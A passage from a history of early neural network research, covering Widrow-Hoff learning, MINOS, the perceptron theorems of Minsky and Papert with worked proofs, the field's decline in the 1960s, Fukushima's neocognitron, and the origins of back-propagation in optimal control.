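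Rosenblatt proposed to explore this one by simulation first. He had some hope for a scheme he was already testing on the Burroughs computer, in which small random changes to the weights become permanent if an improvement follows and fade otherwise. The scheme would not need to identify which R-unit had made the error.

Rosenblatt thought the most baffling obstacles were separating figures from their background and recognising abstract relations. He called the problems listed before those two, including finding an efficient way to train the earlier connections, "mopping-up" operations.

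## Why the first wave of research stalled, 1961 to 1971

Other researchers were looking for a way to train the earlier connections. In 1961, J. K. Hawkins reviewed the field for American radio engineers and gave exclusive-or as an example of a function that a single threshold unit cannot compute. The share of functions such a unit can compute shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. A unit with two on-off inputs can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions, but a unit with four can compute only 1,882 of 65,536. Networks with several layers can compute any function, but Hawkins reported that nobody had found general criteria for teaching the intermediate layers.

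*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) cites this review to show that the people building neural networks knew their main problem long before Minsky and Papert published their 1969 book on perceptrons. Olazaran, a sociologist, interviewed many of those involved. Two of the groups he studied, both in California, got stuck at the same point as Rosenblatt.

### The Widrow-Hoff rule and MADALINE

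Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his student Marcian Hoff worked with a single threshold unit that they called ADALINE, for "adaptive linear neuron". Its output is +1 or −1. Their training rule, published in 1960, closely resembles Rosenblatt's error correction. But Rosenblatt compared the target t with the unit's output, while Widrow and Hoff compared it with the weighted sum s, before the threshold:

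change in wᵢ = η (t − s) xᵢ

Suppose the target is +1 and the sum is 0.2. The output is already +1, so Rosenblatt's rule changes nothing. The Widrow-Hoff rule still computes an error of 0.8 and adjusts the weights to bring the sum closer to 1.

This rule is gradient descent. If the error measure for one example is ½(t − s)², its slope with respect to wᵢ is −(t − s)xᵢ, and the rule moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. It is usually called the least-mean-squares rule because it reduces the average squared error over the examples. Widrow later recalled that the rule had existed for several months before anyone noticed that it followed the gradient.

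Widrow told Olazaran that he once took an ADALINE, a machine the size of a small suitcase, to Cornell and solved a small problem with it in front of Rosenblatt and his students. He said they then had great trouble getting the Mark I to solve it. Widrow saw no point in the random wiring of the A-units because he thought it only broke up any structure in a picture.

For harder problems, Widrow's group built MADALINE, in which several ADALINEs receive the same inputs and a fixed output unit takes a majority vote. If the vote is wrong, the machine changes as few ADALINEs as possible, choosing those closest to switching. Suppose three ADALINEs have sums of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.9, and the answer should be +1. They vote +1, −1 and −1, so one of the −1 votes must change. The second ADALINE is closer to switching than the third, so the machine changes only the second. William Ridgway, another of Widrow's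 students, found in 1962 that this usually led to a solution if one existed.

The method solves the credit assignment problem by assigning responsibility for an error to the unit whose output is easiest to change. Unlike Rosenblatt's back-propagating error correction, it is deterministic and takes account of how far each unit's sum is from the threshold. But it breaks Rosenblatt's local information rule, because some part of the machine has to compare the sums of all the units.

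Widrow also tried to train both layers. His 1962 procedure first looked for the smallest set of first-layer units that would correct the output if switched, and changed the second layer only if there was no such set. He reported success with three units in the first layer and one in the second. But the procedure was not guaranteed to work, and his group never found a general rule for larger networks, although he told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried".

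### MINOS

The other Californian group was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park. Rosenblatt had turned up there uninvited in about 1959, looking for engineers who could make a better adjustable weight than his motor-driven potentiometers. Charles Rosen and Ted Brain took up the problem, and from 1960 the US Army paid for a large project. They called their machine MINOS.

In the first version, 100 lenses made 100 copies of the picture, and each copy passed through a photographic mask that picked out one feature. The group designed this stage by hand, inspired by Hubel's work on the cat. The resulting 100 on-off signals went to 66 threshold units through 6,600 trainable weights, which the machine stored in magnetic cores. Fixed majority votes within groups of 11 units then gave the answer. Like MADALINE, MINOS therefore had one layer of trainable connections followed by a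 fixed one.

In an early test, MINOS had to sort 75 slides into 15 types of map symbol, each shown in five slightly shifted or rotated versions. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes through the slides, when the projector broke down. MINOS had trained on these same slides, so it would probably have done worse on new ones. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, wrote in 1965 that no efficient rules existed for training all the layers of such a machine. Rosen told Olazaran that this was their "most critical" problem.

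### The threshold and the gradient

Widrow had a gradient rule and a two-layer network, but he could not apply the rule to the network. The Widrow-Hoff rule avoids the threshold by comparing a unit's sum, before thresholding, with a target, and a hidden unit has no target. A hidden unit's sum can affect the final error only through the unit's on-off output, so the gradient is zero, as it would have been for Rosenblatt's A-units.

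Removing the threshold from the hidden units would restore the gradient, but it would also make the extra layer useless. Suppose two hidden units simply pass on their sums, h₁ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and h₂ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The output unit's sum is then

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ = (v₁a₁ + v₂b₁)x₁ + (v₁a₂ + v₂b₂)x₂

which a single unit connected directly to the inputs could compute. Back-propagation needs hidden units between these extremes, with an output that changes smoothly but is not simply proportional to the sum.

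Meanwhile, the Widrow-Hoff rule worked very well on problems that needed only one unit with no threshold. In the mid-1960s, Widrow's group used it for antennas that learned to reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to correct distortion and cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow could prove that these applications worked, and he stopped working on neural networks. He told Olazaran that the main reason, if there was one, was his failure to train several layers.

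SRI's group left neural-network research at about the same time, as its funding ran out. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The group then built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions using a symbolic model of its surroundings.

### The theorems in *Perceptrons*

Marvin Minsky had been at school with Rosenblatt in New York, and people remembered enjoying their arguments at conferences around 1960. Minsky had experimented with neural networks himself before turning to symbolic AI. Seymour Papert, a mathematician, joined him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, and the two set out to prove what perceptrons could and could not do. They published their results in the book *Perceptrons* (1969).

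They had published many of the main proofs two years earlier. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, study predicates, which are yes-or-no properties of a picture, such as whether it is all in one piece. A perceptron computes a predicate if it answers yes exactly when

α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … > θ

Here each φ is the output of an A-unit, either 0 or 1, and each α is a trainable weight. The order of a predicate is the smallest number k such that some perceptron can compute the predicate with no A-unit connected to more than k points of the picture. There can be any number of A-units, and each can compute any function of its inputs, including functions that a threshold unit cannot. A high order is therefore a serious obstacle, because even a perceptron with unlimited A-units needs some that are connected to many points.

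Some properties have a surprisingly low order. A solid shape is convex if, for every two points in it, the point halfway between them is in it too. A perceptron can have one A-unit for each pair of points that switches on if both points are lit and their midpoint is dark. The shape is convex if none of these A-units is on. Each A-unit depends on only three points, so convexity has an order of at most 3.

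Parity is the opposite extreme. The task is to say whether the number of lit points is odd, and its order is the number of points in the whole grid. At least one A-unit must look at every point. With two points, this is exclusive-or. The proof for three points, x₁, x₂ and x₃, shows how the general one works:

1. Suppose that no A-unit looks at more than two points. Any on-off function of two points is a combination of a constant, the points themselves and their product. For example, "x₁ or x₂" is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. So the R-unit's total is a combination of a constant, the three points and the three products of pairs.
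2. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so the perceptron must still be right if the points swap places. Adding up the totals for all six arrangements gives a new total that also computes parity. In this total, all three points have the same weight, a, and all three pairs have the same weight, b.
3. If n points are lit, then n(n − 1)/2 pairs have both points lit. With the threshold included in the constant c, the total is S(n) = c + an + bn(n − 1)/2.
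4. Parity requires S(1) and S(3) to be above zero, and S(0) and S(2) to be zero or below. It follows that S(3) − 3S(2) + 3S(1) − S(0) is above zero. But for any formula of the kind in step 3, this expression is exactly zero, whatever a, b and c are.

The total S has to rise, fall and rise again as n goes from 0 to 3, but its graph is a parabola, which can turn only once. On a larger grid, the total must change sign each time another point lights up, so the formula needs as many powers of n as there are points.

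An A-unit that looks at all three points solves the problem. The total

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

is 0, 1, 0 and 1 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. But the largest weight doubles with every point added. On the Mark I's grid of 400 points, the same formula would need a weight of 2³⁹⁹, and Minsky and Papert prove that such growth is unavoidable if each A-unit switches on only when all its points are lit. They call this "practically fatal" for a learning machine.

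### Connectedness

A picture is connected if its lit points form a single piece. Minsky and Papert first considered perceptrons in which each A-unit receives input from only a small region of the picture. An example picture has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar.

| Left link | Right link | Connected? | R-unit's total |
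|---|---|---|---|
| to the top | to the top | no | A |
| to the bottom | to the top | yes | B |
| to the top | to the bottom | yes | C |
| to the bottom | to the bottom | no | D |

If the bars are long enough, no A-unit receives input from both ends. Moving the left link therefore changes the total by the same amount wherever the right link is, so D − C = B − A, or D = B + C − A. Since B and C must be above the threshold and A must not be, D is also above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last picture as connected. This is essentially the exclusive-or argument, with the two links in place of the two inputs.

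Letting A-units take their points from anywhere on the grid doesn't help much. Suppose every odd-numbered row is fully lit and the even-numbered rows are only partly lit. The picture is connected if each even row has at least one lit point. If there are m even rows, each 4m² points long, Minsky and Papert show that some A-unit must look at m or more points. Their proof uses a series of pictures that alternates between connected and disconnected 2m times, and a formula built from smaller A-units cannot change sign that often. The order of connectedness therefore grows without limit as the grid grows. They estimate that a grid of 100 by 100 points with its opposite edges joined needs A-units that each look at many hundreds of points.

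Minsky and Papert describe an ordinary step-by-step program that does much better. It scans the grid and traces the outlines it finds, storing only two positions at a time.

### Which networks the proofs cover

These theorems show that suitable weights do not exist, so no training method could find them. They apply to networks with a single layer of trainable weights, in which each A-unit receives signals from a limited number of points or a limited region. The Mark I was such a network, since each A-unit received signals from only a small share of the grid's 400 points.

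These results do not apply if hidden units can receive input from the whole picture, and the 1967 paper contains an example. A Gamba machine, which the physicist Augusto Gamba had proposed and built, has a first layer of threshold units that can each receive input from every point. For three points, parity can be computed with three such units, which switch on when more than 0, more than 1 and more than 2 points are lit and have output weights of +1, −1 and +1. The output is then 0, 1, 0 and 1 when 0, 1, 2 and 3 points are lit. This extends the two-unit network for exclusive-or, and a grid of any size needs only about one hidden unit per point.

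Minsky and Papert did not think this would get very far. They were "quite certain" that deeper geometric properties were still out of reach, and conjectured that connectedness would require nearly as many hidden units as there are closed curves that can be drawn on the grid. But they admitted that they did not understand such machines well. They had no theorem, because their method of averaging over arrangements did not work for the weights inside the hidden units.

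The 1969 book was just as brief on the subject. In it, Minsky and Papert listed the perceptron's attractions, including its simplicity and its learning theorem, and saw no reason to think that they would carry over to networks with many layers. They considered it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem. They were partly right, in that back-propagation turned out to be useful, although it has no guarantee comparable to Rosenblatt's.

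In a 1970 review, H. D. Block, Rosenblatt's colleague at Cornell, replied that supporters of the perceptron had regarded the simple version as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert treated it as the final structure. He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a brain model should not be able to either. This is a good answer on parity but less convincing on connectedness. Overlapping figures had been a practical problem for MINOS, and Rosenblatt himself had called separating figures from their background one of the most baffling obstacles.

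### Did the book end the research?

According to the popular account, *Perceptrons* killed neural networks. Minsky encouraged this view in a 1981 *New Yorker* interview, saying that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those". Papert's *One AI or Many?* (1988) retells the account as a version of Snow White. Two sister sciences, neural networks and symbolic AI, get on well until a rich lord arrives with research money. The second sister grows jealous and sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the first. They bring back a pig's heart instead of hers, because the book's proofs concerned only one-layer networks.

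Olazaran dates the decline to before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. Widrow's group and the SRI group had both left neural network research by about 1966, and he describes the book as the last push in a controversy that was already going against neural networks. Much of his evidence is what people remembered more than twenty years later, but these two groups left too early for the book to have driven them out. The book's arguments could still have had some influence, because Minsky had been making them in public for years. Minsky had also consulted for SRI, and Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced its change of direction.

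Olazaran goes further and argues that the technical arguments did not decide the matter. In his view, the theorems could be interpreted in more than one way, and Minsky and Papert's interpretation prevailed because symbolic AI had the money, the computers and the institutions. This seems right about the leap from theorems on one-layer networks to the rejection of all neural networks. It is less persuasive about why the builders gave up, since Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson all told him about a technical obstacle, their failure to find a way to train more than one layer.

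Money certainly mattered. For ten years from 1964, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about three quarters of American funding for AI, most of it to a few centres of symbolic AI, such as MIT. ARPA could award hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, while the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main supporter, typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared.

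Papert says that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing funds and effort wasted on misleading attempts at practical applications, and he admits to "some hostility" in the energy behind the book. But he says they mainly wanted to answer the more fundamental question of which tasks suit which machines. By his account, more than half of the book reports things that perceptrons can do. He blames the culture of AI for the fact that people in the field read the book as a verdict on all neural networks, saying they wanted a single mechanism that would explain everything.

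Minsky told Olazaran that there were perhaps thousands of projects in the early 1960s, "but nothing happened". By 1965, he said, people wanted money for bigger machines that did not seem to be leading anywhere. By his account, the field lacked good ideas, and more money would not have helped. Minsky was not a neutral witness, but Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, also thought a larger machine would have been pointless. Papert said the networks of the 1980s ran on small computers, and researchers could easily have done the same experiments in 1970.

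Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* probably had more effect on what came afterwards. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered their "political hostility" and said that everyone in the field had felt the book's dampening effect. By then few researchers were left to challenge it.

### Rosenblatt's last years

Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons. His last big project was Tobermory, a machine named after the talking cat in a short story by Saki. Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's biology division, told Olazaran that the equipment filled a large room. Tobermory was supposed to see, hear and speak, and to combine sight with sound. If a mouse ran across the room, Tobermory would say that it saw a white object with a long tail making a squeaking noise, and that this must be a mouse.

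Rosenblatt also tested whether brain extracts from trained rats could transfer learning to untrained rats, and he worked on a way to detect planets around other stars from changes in the stars' brightness. Olazaran could find little about how he reacted to *Perceptrons*.

Rosenblatt was losing his research funding by this time. The Mansfield Amendment, which Congress had attached to the defence budget for 1970, restricted military funding to research with a direct military use. O'Brien said that Rosenblatt's grants, once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, had "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt drowned on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday, while sailing with two students in Chesapeake Bay.

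## Feature hierarchies without a back-propagated error, 1959 to 1980

A network can have several layers of feature detectors even if nobody knows how to train them from the error at its output. Between 1959 and 1980, researchers designed such layers by hand, selected them from many candidates, or let them adapt to the pictures that appeared most often. These methods avoided the credit assignment problem by either forming the early features without regard to errors on the final task or selecting them one layer at a time.

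### Pandemonium

Oliver Selfridge, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, presented one such design at a symposium in Teddington, near London, in November 1958. Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, calls the units "demons" and arranges them in four levels:

- Data demons hold the input.
- Computational demons each calculate one feature of it.
- Cognitive demons each stand for one possible answer. Each computes a weighted sum of the features and "shouts" more loudly the larger the sum.
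- A decision demon picks the loudest.

A cognitive demon does much the same job as one of Rosenblatt's R-units. But Rosenblatt's basic perceptron kept whatever random A-units it started with, while Selfridge wanted to replace the useless features. His program first adjusts the weights by hill climbing, making small changes and keeping those that improve the overall score. Once the weights have settled, they show how much each computational demon contributes, and the program removes those that contribute little. It makes new demons by altering a good one at random or by joining two good ones with a logical operation such as "and".

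Selfridge favored having many units work in parallel because this is often the easier and more natural way to handle data, and because "quasi-independent modules" are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact.

The score on the final task therefore affects Pandemonium's features only by determining which ones survive. It doesn't show how to improve a feature, so improvements have to come from chance. A feature that would be useful only in combination with one that does not exist yet gets a small weight and disappears. Selfridge's test problem, telling dots from dashes in hand-sent Morse code, was also modest, and he did not suggest that the program could learn to type from hearing speech.

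### Simple and complex cells

The most influential hierarchy of the period was a description of part of the cat's brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, at Harvard Medical School, shone patterns of light on a screen in front of anaesthetised cats and recorded from one cell of the visual cortex at a time. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reports on 303 cells from 40 cats and classifies 233 of the cells as simple and 70 as complex.

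A cell's receptive field is the part of the retina where light can affect its firing. A simple cell's field has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight boundaries between them. Many of these cells respond best to a slit of light that just fills a narrow excitatory strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees, or moving it into an inhibitory region, usually weakens the response greatly or abolishes it. Lighting the whole field has little effect because the excitation and inhibition nearly cancel out.

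Complex cells also need a line or edge at the right angle, but it can be anywhere in the field. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size, but it responded to a horizontal slit anywhere in its field, which was 3 degrees across. The cell fired when the light went on if the slit was in the lower half, and when the light went off if the slit was in the upper half.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives its input from a set of simple cells that all prefer the same angle but have their fields at slightly different places. An edge at that angle anywhere in the larger area would excite at least one simple cell, which would excite the complex cell. They did not trace these connections, and they warned against taking the scheme literally. Their best evidence was the layout of the cortex. Cells that prefer the same angle lie together in columns about half a millimetre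 wide, with their fields staggered by roughly the distances the scheme requires. Later work complicated the scheme by finding connections that run directly to complex cells from the lateral geniculate body, the relay station between eye and cortex.

Hubel and Wiesel also noticed that the complex cell is less selective about position than the cells that feed it. They thought this loss of information might explain how an animal recognises a shape wherever it appears. A cell that collected signals from the right complex cells would respond to the shape over a range of positions, so the brain would not need a separate cell for every position of every shape.

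### A worked example of pooling

Combining several detectors for the same feature at neighbouring places into one signal is now called pooling. It can be tried on a single row of eight points, each dark (0) or lit (1). Edge detector dᵢ compares point i with the next point to the right and switches on if

xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ > 0.5

so it signals a change from dark to light at that place. Pooling unit P switches on if any of d₂, d₃ and d₄ is on, and Q does the same for d₅, d₆ and d₇. Each is an ordinary threshold unit with weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

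| Row of points | Edge detector that is on | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00111111 | d₂ | 1 | 0 |
| 00011111 | d₃ | 1 | 0 |
| 00001111 | d₄ | 1 | 0 |
| 00000111 | d₅ | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an R-unit learns to respond to the first row. If it receives its input directly from the edge detectors, only its weight from d₂ changes, which doesn't help it respond to the second row, because that row switches on d₃ instead. If it receives its input from P and Q, the weight from P changes, and the R-unit responds correctly to the second and third rows without having been trained on them, a kind of generalisation that the Mark I could not achieve.

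The tolerance also loses information. The row 00101111 has two dark-to-light edges and switches on both d₂ and d₄, but P and Q are the same as for a single edge, so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases. One large pooling step would therefore lose the arrangement of the features as well as their position. It is safer to pool over small areas, detect combinations of the pooled features, and then pool again.

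### Polynomial networks grown layer by layer

In Kiev, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa took a completely different approach. From 1965, they described networks that a computer builds one layer at a time from numerical data. The method became known as the group method of data handling, and on the strength of it some writers now credit Ivakhnenko with founding deep learning. Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, gives the procedure in detail. Each unit has just two inputs, u and v, and its output is

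y = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃u² + a₄v² + a₅uv

The network grows as follows:

1. Split the data into a training set and a testing set.
2. Make a candidate unit for every pair of inputs. Choose its six coefficients by least squares, so that y comes as close as possible to the correct final output on the training set.
3. Measure each candidate's error on the testing set. Keep the best candidates and discard the rest.
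4. Use the outputs of the survivors as inputs for the next layer, and repeat until the error on the testing set stops falling.

Widrow could not train hidden units because they had no targets. Ivakhnenko gave every unit the same target, the correct final answer, and each layer was meant to improve on the previous layer's estimates. He compared this to plant breeding, in which a grower crosses the best plants of each generation, and wrote that complex problems need at least three or four generations.

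Ivakhnenko's main example is a model of the British economy, based on figures for 1954 to 1968. The output is an index calculated from income from employment and gross trading surplus. He chose 14 inputs, which form 91 pairs, so each layer had 91 candidate units, of which he kept 14. The error on the testing set reached its first minimum in the sixth layer. Each layer doubles the highest power in the formula, so the sixth layer computed a polynomial of degree 64. A general polynomial of that degree in 14 inputs has about 10¹⁵ coefficients, far too many to fit directly, whereas each of Ivakhnenko's units has only six.

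He reports an error of 2.71% and calls it extremely low. But the training set had ten points and the testing set only three, chosen from those that varied least. He had also used those three points to select the units in every layer and to decide when to stop adding layers, so they were no longer a fair test. The forecast for 1969 is more informative. The network predicted 0.6978, and the true value was 0.691. The simple trend line that Ivakhnenko had fitted beforehand gave 0.6857, which is slightly closer.

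Using separate data to decide how large a model should be was a sound idea, regardless of the example. The deeper weakness is that each unit has to be a good predictor by itself. Suppose the correct output is the product of four inputs, each +1 or −1. This is parity again, because the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of the inputs are −1. Two layers of Ivakhnenko's units can compute it easily. In the first layer, one unit computes x₁x₂ and another computes x₃x₄, and a unit in the second layer multiplies the results.

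The procedure cannot find this solution. Over all 16 cases, x₁x₂ agrees with the correct output eight times and disagrees eight times. No other function of two inputs does better, so the least-squares fit for every pair is an output that is always 0, and the second layer receives only zeros. The unit x₁x₂ is useful only as an input to a later unit, which does not yet exist when the procedure chooses which units to keep.

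### The cognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima worked at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, in Tokyo. Around 1970, he designed a layered feature detector with fixed connections, based on the visual system. He then wanted the connections to form by themselves, partly because of an experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper. They raised kittens in surroundings painted with stripes of a single orientation, and the kittens ended up with no cortical cells that responded to lines at right angles to the stripes. This suggested that experience helps determine which features the cells detect.

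*Cognitron* (Fukushima, 1975) proposes a learning rule in which the connection from cell x to cell y grows if x is firing and no cell near y is firing more strongly than y. The cells in a small neighbourhood compete, and only the winner learns. Without this competition, neighbouring cells would all learn the same thing, since they receive nearly the same input. Competition increases a slight initial difference between two cells, because the one that responds a little more strongly to a picture wins and becomes better at responding to it. This deals with the symmetry problem that had led Rosenblatt to use chance.

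Each cell has an excitatory input e and an inhibitory input h. Its output is

(1 + e)/(1 + h) − 1

or 0 if this is negative. The inhibitory input depends on the average activity in the area from which the cell draws its signals, while the excitatory input depends on which particular cells are active there. When a firing cell wins, the connections from active cells grow in such a way that, for the current picture, e gains twice as much as h. After many wins both are large and e is about 2h, so the output approaches 2 − 1 = 1. Another picture that is equally bright but lights up fewer than about half of the same points has e below h, and the cell stays silent.

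Fukushima simulated a network with an input layer and three further layers, each a grid of 12 by 12 excitatory cells with as many inhibitory ones. All the trainable connections started at zero. He presented the digits 0 to 4 in turn, without labels. After 20 rounds, most cells in the last layer responded to only one digit. With the letters X, Y, T and Z, which share many strokes, a lot of last-layer cells responded to two or more letters.

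To find out what a cell had learned, he ran the signals backwards through the connections, from that cell to the input layer, and looked at the resulting picture. For one last-layer cell, the picture was blank for the first three rounds, then showed a faint mixture of 2, 0 and 1, and by round 15 showed a stable 2. This backward pass was only for inspection and changed no weights.

The cognitron had no pooling, so it treated a digit in a new position as a new pattern.

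### The neocognitron

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) adds pooling, following Hubel and Wiesel. The network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells, named after simple cells and unrelated to Rosenblatt's S-units, detect features and have trainable connections. C-cells, named after complex cells, have fixed connections. Each C-cell responds strongly if any S-cell in a small area does, and all the S-cells in that area detect the same feature.

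To make this possible, Fukushima grouped the S-cells into planes. All the cells in a plane have the same incoming weights, but each cell applies them at a different position, so the plane detects one feature wherever it appears. In the first S-layer, 256 cells share the same 25 excitatory weights. For each picture, the network finds the S-cell with the strongest response in every small region, across all the planes. If a plane has several of these winners, the network keeps only the strongest. That cell's weights grow in proportion to the signals arriving through them, and every other cell in the plane gets the same change.

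This copying is the least biological part of the model, and Fukushima admitted nobody knew whether or how real nerve cells might do it. He pointed to experiments in which the connections from the eye to the optic tectum, a visual area of the brain, grow back in an orderly way even after half the tectum is removed. According to Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*, these experiments gave him the idea of a "seed cell" from which the rest of the connections could develop.

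The simulated network had a 16 by 16 input grid followed by three pairs of S- and C-layers, with 24 planes in each layer. Fukushima illustrates how such a network could recognise the letter A. First-stage S-cells detect parts of the letter, such as the peak at the top and the joints where the crossbar meets the sides. The C-cells after them tolerate small shifts of each part. A second-stage S-cell responds if the peak and the joints are in roughly the right arrangement, and its C-cells allow further movement. Each plane in the last layer has one C-cell, which covers the whole input. Because each stage allows a little movement, the network also tolerates some distortion, where the parts shift slightly relative to one another.

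Because many patterns can use the same early detectors, Fukushima expected the number of planes to grow much more slowly than the number of patterns. Rosenblatt had already calculated the same saving for the ends of lines.

He reports three experiments:

- **Digits 0 to 4.** Fukushima presented each digit 20 times, at random positions. Each digit then activated a single last-layer cell, which responded to no other digit. Shifts in position made no difference to this, and nor did small changes of shape or size. The network also recognised some examples with noise or missing parts.
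- **X, Y, T and Z.** The network learned to tell these apart too.
- **Digits 0 to 9.** This worked only with carefully adjusted parameters and skilful presentation of the training patterns. Small deviations in either had a critical effect on the result. Fukushima blamed the limit of 24 planes per layer, but his computer did not have enough memory for more.

The neocognitron was a real advance over the perceptron in handling changes of position. Fukushima notes that the digits, unlike the Mark I's letters, did not need to move about during training, and that learning is generally easier if they stay in one place. But there was little evidence of how well the neocognitron could read. Its first training set had one version each of five digits, and Fukushima shows examples of successes without giving an error rate.

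He presented learning without a teacher as one of the network's strengths, but it also means that the features may not suit the task. In 1975, he had listed as an advantage that his rule does not waste cells on features that rarely appear. But a rare feature can be what separates two classes. The letters O and Q differ by one short stroke, and if Q seldom appears, nothing in the rule ensures that any cell learns to detect the stroke, however often the network confuses the two letters. Yann LeCun later trained a network with a similar structure by back-propagation, which lets such mistakes change the early features.

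### How much came from Rosenblatt

Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 that inventors of pattern-recognition machines could freely apply his principles wherever they proved useful. Some of these hierarchies depended on his work much more than others.

Selfridge was Rosenblatt's contemporary but came from a different background. Husbands notes in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge* that Selfridge studied mathematics at MIT under Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He published on pattern recognition by computer in 1955, two years before the first report on the perceptron. Both men spoke at the Teddington symposium.

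Hubel and Wiesel cite other physiologists and anatomists, including Lettvin's group for its work on the frog, but not Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt, however, used Hubel's findings to design his own detectors. The pooling arrangement seems to have been discovered twice, independently. Rosenblatt's laboratory circulated the report containing his version in March 1961, and the journal received Hubel and Wiesel's paper on 31 July of that year.

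Ivakhnenko called his network a perceptron and wrote that it needed at least four layers for complex problems. He evidently took the name and the general layout from Rosenblatt. The rest has other sources. Least squares goes back to Gauss, and he modelled the selection scheme on agriculture. His units do not resemble nerve cells, and he was not trying to explain the brain.

The link to Fukushima is the clearest. His 1975 paper starts from the three-layer perceptron, which had proved less capable than people first hoped, and presents the cognitron as a way to overcome its limits. Fukushima also discusses the four-layer perceptron of Block, Knight and Rosenblatt, pointing out that its self-organising connections join only one pair of layers and that nobody knew whether a deeper network could organise itself in this way. His 1980 paper lists Rosenblatt's book first among earlier models and says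 that most of them handled shifted or distorted patterns poorly. This criticism applies to the three-layer perceptron but not to the hand-built groups in Rosenblatt's chapter 15.

Fukushima took the problem of training more than one layer from the perceptron, and the alternation of detecting and pooling from studies of the cat's visual system. He wanted to do without a teacher because, he argues, supervised learning in a deep network would need someone to tell every intermediate cell how to respond, and it is hard to imagine such a teacher in the brain. Rosenblatt had devised back-propagating error correction so that no one would have to specify those responses. In both papers, Fukushima cites the book that describes this procedure, but he does not mention the procedure itself.

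## The gradient method found elsewhere, 1960 to 1982

Fukushima argued that supervised learning in a deep network would need someone to tell every intermediate cell how to respond. When he published the cognitron in 1975, a calculation that removes this need already existed. Aerospace engineers had been using it since about 1960 to plan the flight of aircraft and missiles.

### Optimal control

In 1952 Arthur Bryson was working for Hughes, an American missile maker, when a safety officer at a desert test range asked how far a missile could glide if its guidance failed after the motor burned out. The standard formula for gliders would have sent it into a loop. A colleague of Bryson's wrote down the right equations, which the best analogue computers of the day could not solve but digital computers later could. By 1961 Bryson was at Harvard and advising another missile maker, Raytheon, where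 Walter Denham worked out how a supersonic interceptor could climb to a given height in the least time.

Problems like these belong to optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards the best result. The difficulty is that a choice early in the climb changes the aircraft's height and speed at every later moment, so it affects the result only indirectly. To calculate the effect, one can divide the flight into short stages:

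xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at stage t, such as height and speed, and uₜ is the control setting, such as how steeply to climb. A layered network has the same form, with its layers as the stages, its units' outputs as the state, and its weights as the control settings. Choosing the early settings is a credit assignment problem.

The gradient method starts with a guess for every setting and works out how a small change in each would alter the final result. It then changes them all a little in the direction that improves the result, and repeats. Henry Kelley published such a method in 1960. Bryson (1961) presented another in *A gradient method for optimizing multi-stage allocation processes*, at a Harvard symposium on digital computers. Bryson later said that the two groups had worked independently.

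Kelley and Bryson both derived their formulas from the calculus of variations, a branch of mathematics that deals with whole curves. In 1962, Stuart Dreyfus found a simpler derivation that uses only the chain rule, the rule for the slope of one function inside another. Many years later, in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, he showed that if one joins all the training examples into a single large network, training it becomes a standard control problem, and back-propagation gives the Kelley-Bryson formulas. Dreyfus had a personal interest in making this connection, but it is mathematically correct.

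### The backward recursion and its cost

The method works for any calculation that produces a series of numbers, each from some of the earlier ones, and ends in a single result. Let λⱼ be the change in the result per unit of change in number j, for very small changes. Then

λⱼ = the sum of λᵢ dᵢⱼ over every number i that is calculated directly from j

where dᵢⱼ is the slope of number i with respect to number j. The λ of the result itself is 1.

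Number j can affect the result only through the numbers calculated directly from it. If their λ values are known, multiplying each by the right slope and adding up gives λⱼ. One therefore starts at the result and works backwards. In this small example, a and b are the inputs and r is the result:

| Number | Calculated as | Value | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | input | 2 | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| b | input | 3 | 2 × 15 + 1 × 6 = 36 |
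| p | a × b | 6 | 9 × 1 + 1 × 6 = 15 |
| q | b + p | 9 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| r | p × q | 54 | 1 |

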